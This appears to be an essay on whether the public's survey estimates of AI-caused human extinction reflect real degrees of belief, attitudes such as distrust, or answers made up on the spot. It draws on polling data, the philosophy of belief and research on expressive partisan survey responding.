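# Do Ordinary People's Probabilities of Human Extinction Express Beliefs or Attitudes?

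## What do people say when asked how likely human extinction is?

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Researchers who study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) discuss nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as possible causes. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a probability, so any estimate rests on judgment. In recent years pollsters and research groups have asked ordinary people as well as specialists for their judgment. Some ask for a percentage, while others offer phrases such as "moderate risk", a list of causes to tick, or an empty box to fill in. Journalists and campaigners cite the results in arguments about how far governments should restrain AI.

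It is unclear how informative the answers are. Few people have reason to estimate the odds of extinction before a researcher asks, and no later event will show, in time to matter, whether their estimates were too high or too low.

### One survey and three averages

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, directly asked US adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered and passed its attention checks. It then adjusted the results statistically to match the US adult population on age, sex, race, income, education, political party and state.

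The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

The mean, median and mode can differ widely for the same set of answers. In an invented example, ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83 per cent. The answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26. The median, the point with half the group on either side, is 15, midway between 10 and 20. The mode, the most common answer, is 1. The three highest answers add up to 193 of the 260. If the person who answered 83 had answered 33 instead, the mean would have dropped to 21, but the median would have stayed at 15.

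Americans on average put the chance of extinction from AI at one in four, but their most common answer is about 1%, so a campaigner and a sceptic can each cite an accurate figure. Rethink Priorities warns that the mean may mislead and recommends showing the whole distribution. Even then, the low end is hard to interpret, because a percentage scale has little room below 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred and someone who thinks it is one in ten million may well give the same answer. The public's estimates are far smaller when researchers ask for them as "1 in X". Some of the answers of 0% and 1% are probably just a way of saying "no".

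The high estimates are puzzling for a different reason. In the same survey, an estimated 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about negative effects of AI in their daily lives. That is hard to reconcile with a 15% chance that everyone dies before 2100, though a person might reasonably see 2100 as a problem for later generations.

Seven weeks earlier, in April 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 and within 50 years, with answers in words instead of numbers. About 66% chose "not at all likely" for the ten-year period. These periods are much shorter than in the June survey, so the results don't contradict each other. But readers would think Americans dismissed the idea if they saw only the April figure, and were close to panic if they saw only the June mean.

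Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer in probabilities may not have a sound grasp of what those probabilities imply, and it expected the wording and response options to affect the answers a good deal. It also compared the public's figures with those of well-known people in the debate (2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher Will MacAskill and over 90% from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) and with the median from a survey of AI researchers (around 5 to 10%). It concluded that the public's figures were not obviously out of line with these estimates. The comparison works only if a Prolific respondent's number is the same sort of thing as Aaronson's, which is in doubt.

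### Which causes people name

Other pollsters don't ask people for a percentage. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 51% called it at least somewhat likely within the next millennium and 18% within the next decade. Another 19% were unsure about the millennium and 16% about the decade.

YouGov also asks people to choose among possible causes of extinction. In the US survey behind *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted on 14–16 August 2025, it showed 1,128 adult citizens a list and asked them to select up to three items, if any, that they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction". The question specifies no time period, and someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still answer it, because respondents only have to compare the causes.

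A list of possible causes suggests answers to respondents, and an open question avoids this. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model, checked the sorting by hand, and compared the results with a 2023 British YouGov poll that had used a list. The table adds the American figures from 2025.

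| Cause | Britain 2023, from a list (Rethink Priorities, citing YouGov) | Britain 2024, no list (Rethink Priorities) | US 2025, from a list (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% | 34% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% | 26% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 17% | 9% | 16% |

Nearly everyone in the British survey without a list gave three answers, whereas people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two, so each share should be higher without the list. The shares for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events are higher. The share for nuclear war is lower, but many people simply wrote "war", and war and weapons of mass destruction together reach 75%. The share for AI is lower by about half, and no similar overlap between answers explains that drop.

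Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI unaided but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, until a pollster's list makes it a respectable answer. If the first explanation is right, some of the people who give a number for AI are considering the question for the first time when they answer it. If the second is right, they already had an opinion, and open questions understate how common it is.

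People's answers to YouGov's 2025 survey may also reflect more than their assessment of danger. Democrats and Republicans chose nuclear war about equally often (56% and 55%), but 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Perhaps the two groups trust different sources and sincerely disagree, or perhaps choosing "climate change" is partly a way of taking a side. For AI the gap was small and ran the other way, with 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans choosing it. Three percent of all respondents, and 6% of adults under 30, chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough idea of how many answers are jokes or careless clicks. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, only 4% named AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, while 42% named nuclear war.

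The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of the risk, runs the longest series of surveys that ask people to name possible causes of extinction without giving them a list. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains that the surveys ask about 300 American adults on Prolific to list, in order of probability, three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who writes AI, robots or computers is counted as aware of extinction risk from AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest wave, in 2026.

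With 300 people, chance alone can move a figure like 34% by about five points in either direction, so the latest rise is probably real, at least among Prolific users. But the survey counts people as "aware" only if they name AI among the main threats, so someone who knows the arguments about AI well but thinks nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are more dangerous counts as unaware. The organisation acknowledges that the method is rough, that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and that the 34% means little by itself. It had also tried asking for probabilities, and the trends were usually similar. But in a discussion of the December 2025 wave, the Existential Risk Observatory author preferred the open question because, if asked for a probability, "many would just give a number (sometimes high)", even if they did not see AI as a risk to human existence at all. This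 is the impression of one researcher who had read the answers, not a measured result.

### The polls of 2026

The newest American polls mostly ask people to answer in words such as "likely" rather than in numerical probabilities. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, left AI off that list. The magazine's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they feel it in their lives. Another possibility is that respondents were not using "likely" in its usual sense.

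Public First, a London research firm, ran the poll that drew most of the headlines. It questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, when warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The "almost certain" share was 17% on both left and right, but 26% on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17% on the right. Overall, 15% saw a very small risk and 7% no threat, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a weaker source because it is a Russian regional site's version of an agency report.

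These phrases don't correspond to fixed probabilities. One person's moderate risk may be 2% and another's 40%. The total also depends on which answers are counted. The two strongest answers add up to 37%. Adding "moderate" gives 63%, the figure Politico used, and adding "very small" gives 78%. The 78% total is arguably the right one for the claim that Americans think AI *could* destroy humanity, since people who see even a very small risk think it could happen.

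Two weeks later the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This question is openly about feeling, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, given what is at stake. The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before. Worry, distrust and high estimates of risk are all common, so it is hard to tell from the totals which of them is causing the others. The news does not help to separate them either, because a summer of frightening stories could raise the numbers by giving people evidence or just by scaring them.

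It is mainly specialist studies that still ask for percentages. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and members of the public how likely a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population is, both from any cause and from AI directly. This threshold is far below extinction, so the results cannot be compared directly with the 15% from 2023. But the study treats the public as forecasters, like the other two groups.

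### From answer to headline

The press usually does the same, with less care. Politico reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted that sentence but changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and paired the figure with a senator's call to "pump the brakes" on AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed closer to the answers. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported fear in its headline, but its standfirst presents the result as something Americans have been persuaded of. Android Central covered an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults, conducted by YouGov for Yahoo, under the headline *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, with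 "will" in place of "could". In the same survey, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reads Politico's numbers quite differently. It warns against taking majority opinion as a guide to reality here, and treats the 63% as a reminder of "the almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI". On this view, the poll measured hostility to AI, which people expressed by answering a question about extinction.

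A respondent's answer of 15% in the 2023 survey can be read in three ways. On the belief reading, it is a forecast, because she already thought AI had about a 15% chance of causing human extinction before anyone asked. On the attitude reading, it is closer to a complaint, because she dislikes what the AI companies are doing and answers 15% to register that. On the nonattitude reading, it is a guess, because she had no view and picked a number that looked modest on a scale running to 100. We can't tell from the answer alone which reading is right, and different respondents may have been doing different things.

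## What could such a number be, if it is not a belief?

Even if few people have a percentage in mind before a pollster asks, their answers may still express beliefs, since people believe many things they have never put into words or numbers. Whether the answers do so depends on what it takes to have a degree of belief. Philosophers have tied degrees of belief to betting and, more broadly, to how a person judges, feels and acts.

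Ruth is an imaginary respondent, a school secretary in her fifties. She follows the news, sometimes uses a chatbot to draft letters to parents, and has a low opinion of the people who run AI companies. A pollster asks her for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and she says 20%.

### Degrees of belief

In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested measuring people's confidence by how far they are prepared to act on it. His example was a walker who comes to a fork, thinks he knows the way, and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the less trouble he will take to ask. If reaching the right place instead of the wrong one is worth £10 to him, and he would put up with at most £2 worth of trouble to ask, then he must think there is a 0.2 chance that he would go wrong without asking. His degree of belief that he knows the way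 is therefore 0.8.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently defined probabilities by the bets a person would accept. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a ticket pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Someone whose degree of belief in rain is 0.8 can buy it for 70p. She has a 0.8 chance of gaining 30p and a 0.2 chance of losing 70p, so her expected gain is 24p minus 14p, or 10p. At 80p, her expected gain is zero. If she cares only about the money, the most she would pay, in pounds, therefore equals her degree of belief.

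Betting also gives a reason why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose she pays 30p for a ticket on rain before noon and sells someone else a ticket on rain at any time today for 20p. She has treated rain before noon as more likely than rain at any time today, and she loses money whatever the weather. She is 10p down if it rains before noon or not at all, and £1.10 down if it rains only later.

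These definitions don't require a belief to be well informed. Ruth could know almost nothing about AI and still have a degree of belief of 0.2 that it will kill everyone, just as real as a meteorologist's 0.2 for rain. So even if the public is ignorant about AI, or its estimates are too high, those estimates could still be beliefs.

But extinction breaks the condition about money. A ticket that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless to Ruth even if she is sure extinction is coming, because nobody will be left to collect. Her betting price would therefore be zero, the same as a sceptic's.

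In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2000) considers much more than betting. He compares believing something to being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person tends to flare up at small provocations, cool off slowly and get frustrated quickly, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting that pattern well enough. In his example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. The more of them she has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes it.

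The pattern for Ruth's 20% might include giving her husband roughly the same odds as she gave the pollster, being horrified but not astonished by news of an AI catastrophe, and concluding that the chance of extinction from any cause must be at least 20%. It would not have to include cashing in her pension. Schwitzgebel allows for what he calls excusing conditions. For example, a man may believe there is beer in his fridge but not mention it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Ruth also has excuses for keeping her pension. By her own estimate, there is an 80% chance that AI will not wipe out humanity this century, and she will need the money decades before 2100.

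Some people fit only part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though they weren't. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. Ruth might be in a similar position if she sincerely meant "20%" on the phone but the thought was unconnected to anything else she felt or did. This is different from having a low degree of belief. A gambler who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on four can be completely settled in that view.

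Other philosophers dispute this account. Schwitzgebel himself says most think that believing something means having a representation of it in the mind, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue against his changes to older dispositional theories. This disagreement matters less for interpreting polls, because if Ruth had a representation of 20% in her mind that never affected what she said, felt or did, no researcher could find it.

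### Attitudes

Philosophers often use "attitude" broadly enough to include belief. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, counts believing, fearing, trusting someone and hating jazz as attitudes. Here the word means only a favourable or unfavourable stance or feeling that cannot be true or false. Ruth's worry about AI may be excessive, and her distrust of the companies may be unfair, but neither is false in the way a mistaken belief about tomorrow's weather is. She can be worried and also have a degree of belief about extinction. The dispute is over which of them, if either, explains why she says 20%.

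### The belief reading

On the belief reading, Ruth had a vague expectation about AI before the pollster called. She had noticed the systems improving quickly and had heard that some of the people who build them were frightened. She also remembered other scares that had come to nothing. She would have disagreed with a friend who told her that extinction was certain or impossible. Anything between about 5% and 30% would have sounded reasonable to her, and 20% is a round number in that range.

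This reading is attractive mainly because it assumes so little. A wedding guest who says, without having counted, that there were about forty people in the room might have said fifty on another day, but his guess still depends on what he saw. It also doesn't matter much that Ruth had never considered the question. Salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and Ruth could have been disposed to find extinction unlikely but possible before anyone asked.

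Ordinary error can also explain some odd features of the aggregate results. Suppose ten people all have a degree of belief of 2%, and they answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10 and 50. The median is 2, but the mean is 7.6, nearly four times what any of them believes, because someone at 2% can err upwards by as much as 98 points but downwards by only two. A high mean is therefore weak evidence that people are venting their anger at AI companies.

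The belief reading can allow only so much error. If Ruth could just as easily have said 1% or 70%, it would make little sense to claim that she had reported an expectation of around 20% with some noise.

### The attitude reading

On the attitude reading, Ruth's number depends mainly on how she feels about AI. For example, she may think the chance is about 2% but deliberately say 20%. She loses nothing by exaggerating, nobody can check her answer, and journalists may well report the average answer. If she wants the government to restrain AI companies, 20% is more useful to her than 2%. She may also enjoy saying it. Experiments on partisan survey answers suggest that some people misreport what they think, though the overall distortion looks modest.

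Ruth could also be engaging in response substitution, without trying to influence anybody. In the usual example, a diner gets good service and terrible food. If he is asked only about the service, he may call it terrible because it is his only chance to complain. Ruth wants to say that she doesn't trust the people in charge of AI, but the pollster asks for a percentage, so she gives a high one. Talking Points Memo interpreted Politico's 63% in much the same way. If that interpretation is right about people like Ruth, they should give lower numbers when a pollster first lets them say how much they dislike AI.

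In both of these cases Ruth has a lower degree of belief that she isn't reporting. But her feelings could also affect the number even if she answers as honestly as she can. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues distinguish between reacting to danger quickly and intuitively and analysing it with logic and evidence. A request for a percentage seems to call for analysis. Ruth has very little to analyse, but she does know how the idea of powerful AI makes her feel.

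Psychologists call this short cut the affect heuristic. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define "affect" as a conscious or unconscious sense that something is good or bad. They propose that people use this overall impression as a cue when they judge a risk, because it is easier than weighing pros and cons or recalling many relevant examples.

The evidence began with a puzzle about how people judge risks and benefits. The more beneficial people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. Yet among real activities, risk and benefit should, if anything, tend to rise together, because society would ban most things that were dangerous and useless. The pattern in people's judgments makes sense if both ratings come from a general liking or disliking of the technology.

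Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reasoned in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people in a hurry would rely more on such feelings. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and nuclear power, on seven-point scales. About half had as long as they liked, and the rest had 5.2 seconds per item. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The average was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For chemical plants, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.62.

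This is suggestive, but the experiment was small. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, time pressure made less difference (−0.33 without it and −0.45 with it), and the gap was only marginally significant. The inverse relationship also has an explanation that relies less on emotion. When asked how risky something is, people may subtract its benefits from its dangers and report the net result.

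In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about a technology's risks or benefits and looked at whether the other rating changed. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the US and Britain, using nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They confirmed the general inverse relationship between risk and benefit ratings, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits (for example, that natural gas can't run a fridge motor) did not rate it as riskier. They point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the relationship.

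That exception matters for Ruth. If thinking AI is useless makes people inflate their estimates of extinction, then reading about low benefits should make other technologies seem more dangerous too. In this experiment it didn't. Perhaps learning the limitations of natural gas doesn't upset people much, whereas Ruth strongly distrusts AI companies. Both sets of researchers also asked people to rate how risky things were on a short scale, and "risky" can mean bad as well as likely to cause harm. It is plausible that these findings extend to percentage estimates of extinction, but that needs separate evidence.

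People's feelings about a risk can also differ from their estimates of it. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) point out that many people are terrified of plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but hardly worry about car accidents, which are more likely. They argue that fear depends partly on factors that don't belong in a calculation of the risk, such as how soon the danger might arrive. When fear and judgment conflict, fear often determines what people do.

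Someone can believe in a danger that is too remote to frighten her, which may be why estimates in the June 2023 survey were high while worry was low. People who give high estimates without being worried are a problem for the attitude reading, because they should be worried if a high number is just a way of expressing worry. Some of them, however, may have been expressing distrust or disapproval instead.

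### When a number comes from dread

Suppose Ruth asks herself how likely human extinction is, feels dread, and concludes that the chance must be about 20%. The dread explains why she didn't say 2%, but she is still answering the same question without exaggerating, and she believes her answer is true.

This could still be a real belief even if it has the wrong source. People often form beliefs out of jealousy, hope or family loyalty, and we usually accept that they hold those beliefs, though for bad reasons. Ramsey and de Finetti also don't specify where a degree of belief has to come from.

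A feeling can sometimes be a good reason. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research on patients with certain kinds of brain damage who can still reason well but lack normal emotional reactions to their options. These patients make much worse decisions about risk. Ruth's distrust might sum up what she has noticed over the years about how companies behave when there is money to be made. Careless companies are more likely to cause disasters, so her distrust is both a feeling about the people in charge and some evidence for a higher number.

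On Schwitzgebel's account, whether Ruth believes her number depends a good deal on what happens after the call. If the dread passes by the evening and she then finds 20% ridiculous, she believed it at most in a thin and temporary way. If she still thinks it a week later, tells her husband, and draws conclusions from it, there is no good reason not to call it a belief. Inference from feeling still fits the attitude reading, because the feeling makes the number high, but a test that detects only insincerity will miss it.

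### The nonattitude reading

Perhaps Ruth had no view. She knew what AI and extinction were, but had never connected them, and had no sense of whether the chance was one in five or one in a million. The pollster wanted a number from 0 to 100. Zero seemed dismissive, since he wouldn't have asked if the idea were absurd, and 50 seemed hysterical, so she settled on 20. If he had asked her to complete "1 in …", she might have said a thousand and felt just as comfortable.

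The argument for this reading is that the question is so unusual. People get some practice judging the chance of rain or of a late train, and they find out whether they were right, but they get no such practice with extinction. People who agree to take a survey also tend to answer its questions, out of politeness or because they want to finish and be paid. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many answers about ordinary policy issues did not reflect settled opinions, and extinction is much further from most people's lives.

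Showing that Ruth made up her answer on the spot doesn't settle whether it expresses a belief. Psychologists who study surveys generally think that people put most of their answers together when asked, from whatever comes to mind. The wedding guest does this too, but on this reading he uses his memory of the room, while Ruth uses the wording of the question and the ends of the scale. On Schwitzgebel's account, this difference matters because a tendency to say "20%" in reply to one question, with no related tendencies to feel, conclude or do anything, is too little to count as a belief.

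### Telling the readings apart

Researchers can try to tell the readings apart by changing the question, asking further questions, or raising the stakes. If Ruth has a belief, her answers in percentages and in odds should be roughly equivalent. If she is expressing a feeling, the two answers may differ a lot, since "20%" and "1 in 100" can both sound suitably alarming, but she should still give a higher probability than less worried people do on either scale. If she has no view, her rank among respondents should change as well.

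People can break the rules of probability through carelessness or poor arithmetic even when they are reporting a belief, so violations alone don't settle the question. The pattern of violations is more informative. Someone guided by dread might give extinction from AI a higher chance than extinction from all causes together, because she dreads AI in particular. A person with no view should make errors in all directions, unless the questions appear side by side and she adjusts her answers to match.

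Interviewing Ruth again next month would help to rule out the nonattitude reading, but it would do little to separate the other two, because distrust can last as long as a belief. Asking her about policy would also do little, since she will probably support restrictions on AI whether she thinks it may kill everyone or merely dislikes the companies. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare people who are equally worried and distrustful and see whether those who give higher numbers still want more restrictions.

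Her private behaviour is harder still to interpret. If she said 20% for effect, or picked it off the scale, she has no reason to change her life, but she has little more reason if she believes it, because nothing she does by herself will reduce the risk much. If she does stop using the chatbot, she may be acting on fear rather than on her estimate, as Loewenstein and colleagues would expect.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to stop exaggerating deliberately, and perhaps to answer the question they were asked. But if Ruth sincerely inferred her number from her dread, payment gives her no reason to lower it, though it may make her think again. Researchers would also need to base the payment on something other than the real outcome, since nobody can pay her after an extinction.

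In the table, the last column marks the readings that each test fails to separate.

| Test | Belief reading | Attitude reading | Nonattitude reading | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of format | Answers stay roughly equivalent | The number may change a lot, but the order of people stays similar | Both the number and the order of people change | **Attitude and nonattitude** on the number; **belief and attitude** on the order |
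| Rules of probability | People mostly keep them, with some slips | People break them most for the causes they dread or resent | People break them often, in no consistent direction | **Attitude and nonattitude**, unless the errors show a pattern |
| Repeat interview | Similar answers, apart from the effect of news | Similar answers while the feeling lasts | Only a weak link between the two answers | **Belief and attitude** |
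| Policy support | Higher numbers go with more support for restrictions | The same, but the link fades among people with equal worry and distrust | Little or no link | **Belief and attitude**, unless researchers also measure feelings |
| Private behaviour | Small changes, where a useful step exists | No change if people exaggerate or substitute; some avoidance if they feel dread | No change | **Attitude (without dread) and nonattitude**; belief comes close |
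| Payment for accuracy | The average stays about the same | The average falls if people exaggerate or substitute, but not if they infer it from feeling | No consistent change in the average | **Belief, nonattitude and inference from feeling** |

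## Do people tell pollsters things they do not believe?

If Ruth thinks the chance of extinction is 2% but says 20% to make a point, she is misreporting. Political scientists have looked for such misreporting for about two decades, mostly in American Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. For example, Republicans are more likely to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Many scholars have taken such gaps to mean that the two parties perceive the facts differently, but the gaps may also come from expressive responding, in which people give answers that suit their loyalties or feelings better than their underlying perceptions do. Because these questions have right answers, researchers can pay people for answering correctly and see whether the gaps shrink.

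### Paying for correct answers

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, model a respondent who likes being accurate but also enjoys supporting her side. Suppose a Democrat chooses between two answers, one of which makes Democrats look good. She thinks the flattering answer has a probability *p* of being right, she gets pleasure *c* from giving it, and she earns a payment *I* if her answer is correct. The flattering answer is worth (1 + *I*) × *p* + *c* to her, and the other is worth (1 + *I*) × (1 − *p*), where the 1 is the value she puts on honesty. She gives the flattering answer if *c* is at least (1 + *I*) × (1 − 2*p*).

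If she thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being right, she will give it without payment as long as *c* is at least 0.4. With a payment of 1, *c* has to be at least 0.8. A Democrat whose *c* is 0.5 will therefore give the answer that flatters her party if she is unpaid, but not if the payment is 1. But if she has no idea which answer is right, *p* is 0.5 and the threshold is zero whatever the payment, so paying her won't change her answer.

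Bullock and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 419 partisans in October 2008. Everyone had 20 seconds per question, which left little time to look anything up. For each correct answer, about half of them got an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, with each entry worth perhaps 17 cents. On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the gap between the average Democratic and Republican answers was 11.8% of the scale among people not offered the prize and 5.3% among those who were, a fall of 55%.

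Their second experiment, in 2012, used 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The gap was 14.5% of the scale among people paid a flat fee, and 60% smaller, at 5.8%, among those who earned between 10 cents and a dollar per correct answer. A third group could also earn a smaller sum by choosing "don't know". Their gap was 2.8%, and 48% of their answers were "don't know", even though choosing it meant giving up the chance to cheer for their party or earn a larger payment. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, report that when people could choose "don't know" but earned nothing by it, only 15% of answers were "don't know". So many people will answer a factual question as if they had a view unless someone pays them to admit that they don't. In the journal version of the paper, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) conclude that Americans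 know little about politics but often recognise their own ignorance.

Payment also weakened the link between people's factual answers and how they intended to vote. Among unpaid respondents in 2008, a one-standard-deviation shift towards the Democratic view of the facts was associated with a 22-point increase in the chance of intending to vote for Barack Obama. Among those with a chance of the prize, the increase was 13 points. Some of the original link seems to have come from people expressing party loyalty in both answers, which is a reason for caution about any correlation between extinction estimates and political opinions.

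Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found much the same in nationally representative samples from 2004 and 2008. They asked about topics such as unemployment and the federal debt, counted the errors that made the respondent's party look good, and subtracted those that made it look bad. The difference was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points when people earned a dollar or two per correct answer. In 2008 they also told some people that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy really mattered. This worked about as well as payment. The difference was 3.4 points with the message, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither.

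Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless something motivates them not to. An appeal to answer accurately would be useful in surveys about extinction, because it requires neither money nor a known correct answer. But Bullock and Lenz report that brief appeals had no clear effect in other experiments, including one by Bullock's group.

### Misreporting and biased inference

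Partisans in these experiments gave different answers when they were paid to be correct, but their unpaid answers were not necessarily lies. A Republican asked whether unemployment rose under Obama may know that it fell and say that it rose, which is misreporting, or "cheerleading". Or he may be unsure, think of a cousin who lost his job, and stop there because the memory supports the answer he prefers. Bullock and Lenz call this congenial inference. In that case he believes his answer, at least while he is giving it, though he might have remembered other things if he had tried harder.

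Payment could reduce either behaviour, because it rewards both honesty and effort. It could also make people reconsider a rule of thumb they had used honestly. Someone who thinks Republicans generally manage the economy badly may guess that inflation rose under Reagan because she has no other clue. Ruth could be using her distrust of AI companies in the same way.

To isolate misreporting, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks looked for a question that needed no memory or reasoning. In 2017 Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds and asked which had more people. About 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats picked Trump's crowd, which was visibly smaller. Bullock and Lenz, who group the results by vote, report that 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Clinton voters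 answered wrongly. Schaffner and Luks argue in Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* that a wrong answer could really only come from people knowingly supporting their team.

That is hard to dispute. FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Ross and Levy replicated the result in 2023, though with a smaller effect. In a second case, from Florida, a sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by mail told a survey that they usually voted in person, after Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020. Still, about 85% of Trump voters in the original study did not pick the wrong photograph, when the crowds were in the news and a wrong answer carried no penalty.

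Other partisan claims look much more sincere. Bullock and Lenz describe an experiment by the political scientist Adam Berinsky in which some people could finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. The offer made almost no difference, as 42% of Republicans who received it endorsed the rumour, compared with 44% of those who did not. Berinsky also ran a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they believe, but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without the rumour suggested that 37% of Republicans believed it.

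Some partisans invest according to their views. Bullock and Lenz cite a finding that mutual-fund managers favour businesses run by people from their own party, even though this lowers their returns.

### The later, smaller estimate

Pooling the raw data from 44 American studies, with about 71,000 respondents, gives a lower estimate of expressive answering than the early experiments did. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans falls by roughly a quarter, from about 19% of the scale under ordinary conditions to about 14% when researchers use payment or some other method to discourage expressive answers. Payment reduces the gap by about a third, while requests for honesty or accuracy have a much smaller effect and list experiments show none.

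The early figures probably overstate the effect of payment a little. In their 2008 experiment, Bullock and colleagues kept only the questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed, then measured the effect of payment against those same unpaid answers. Some of these questions will have shown a clear difference partly by chance, which makes the starting gap look too big. On the other hand, a quarter could be too low, because weak incentives may leave some expressive answers in place.

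Democrats and Republicans also agree more than readers of the headlines would expect. When Democrats give a high average answer to a question, Republicans usually do too. Across 242 questions, many of which researchers chose because they expected bias, the correlation between the parties' average answers is 0.81 without any treatment and 0.86 with it.

Researchers still can't say who answers expressively. The pooled data don't clearly show either of the expected patterns, that strong partisans do it more than weak ones and that educated people are better at spotting which answer helps their side.

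Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for insincerity on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous". They think that when an experiment changes what partisans say, it is often because stated beliefs are interchangeable ways of justifying an allegiance. A Republican who concedes that unemployment fell can complain about the debt instead and still vote the same way. On this view, a partisan who gives a false answer may not be hiding any firm belief. Someone hostile to AI might likewise talk about extinction in one conversation and job losses in the next, without her hostility depending on either.

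### Asking the unasked question

The diner who called good service terrible would presumably rate it more fairly if he could complain about the food first. To test for this kind of misreporting, researchers guess what respondents would rather be asked, ask a random half of them that question first, and compare the two halves' answers to the original question. The method doesn't reward extra effort or accuracy, so a difference between the halves is better evidence of misreporting than a change in answers when respondents are paid.

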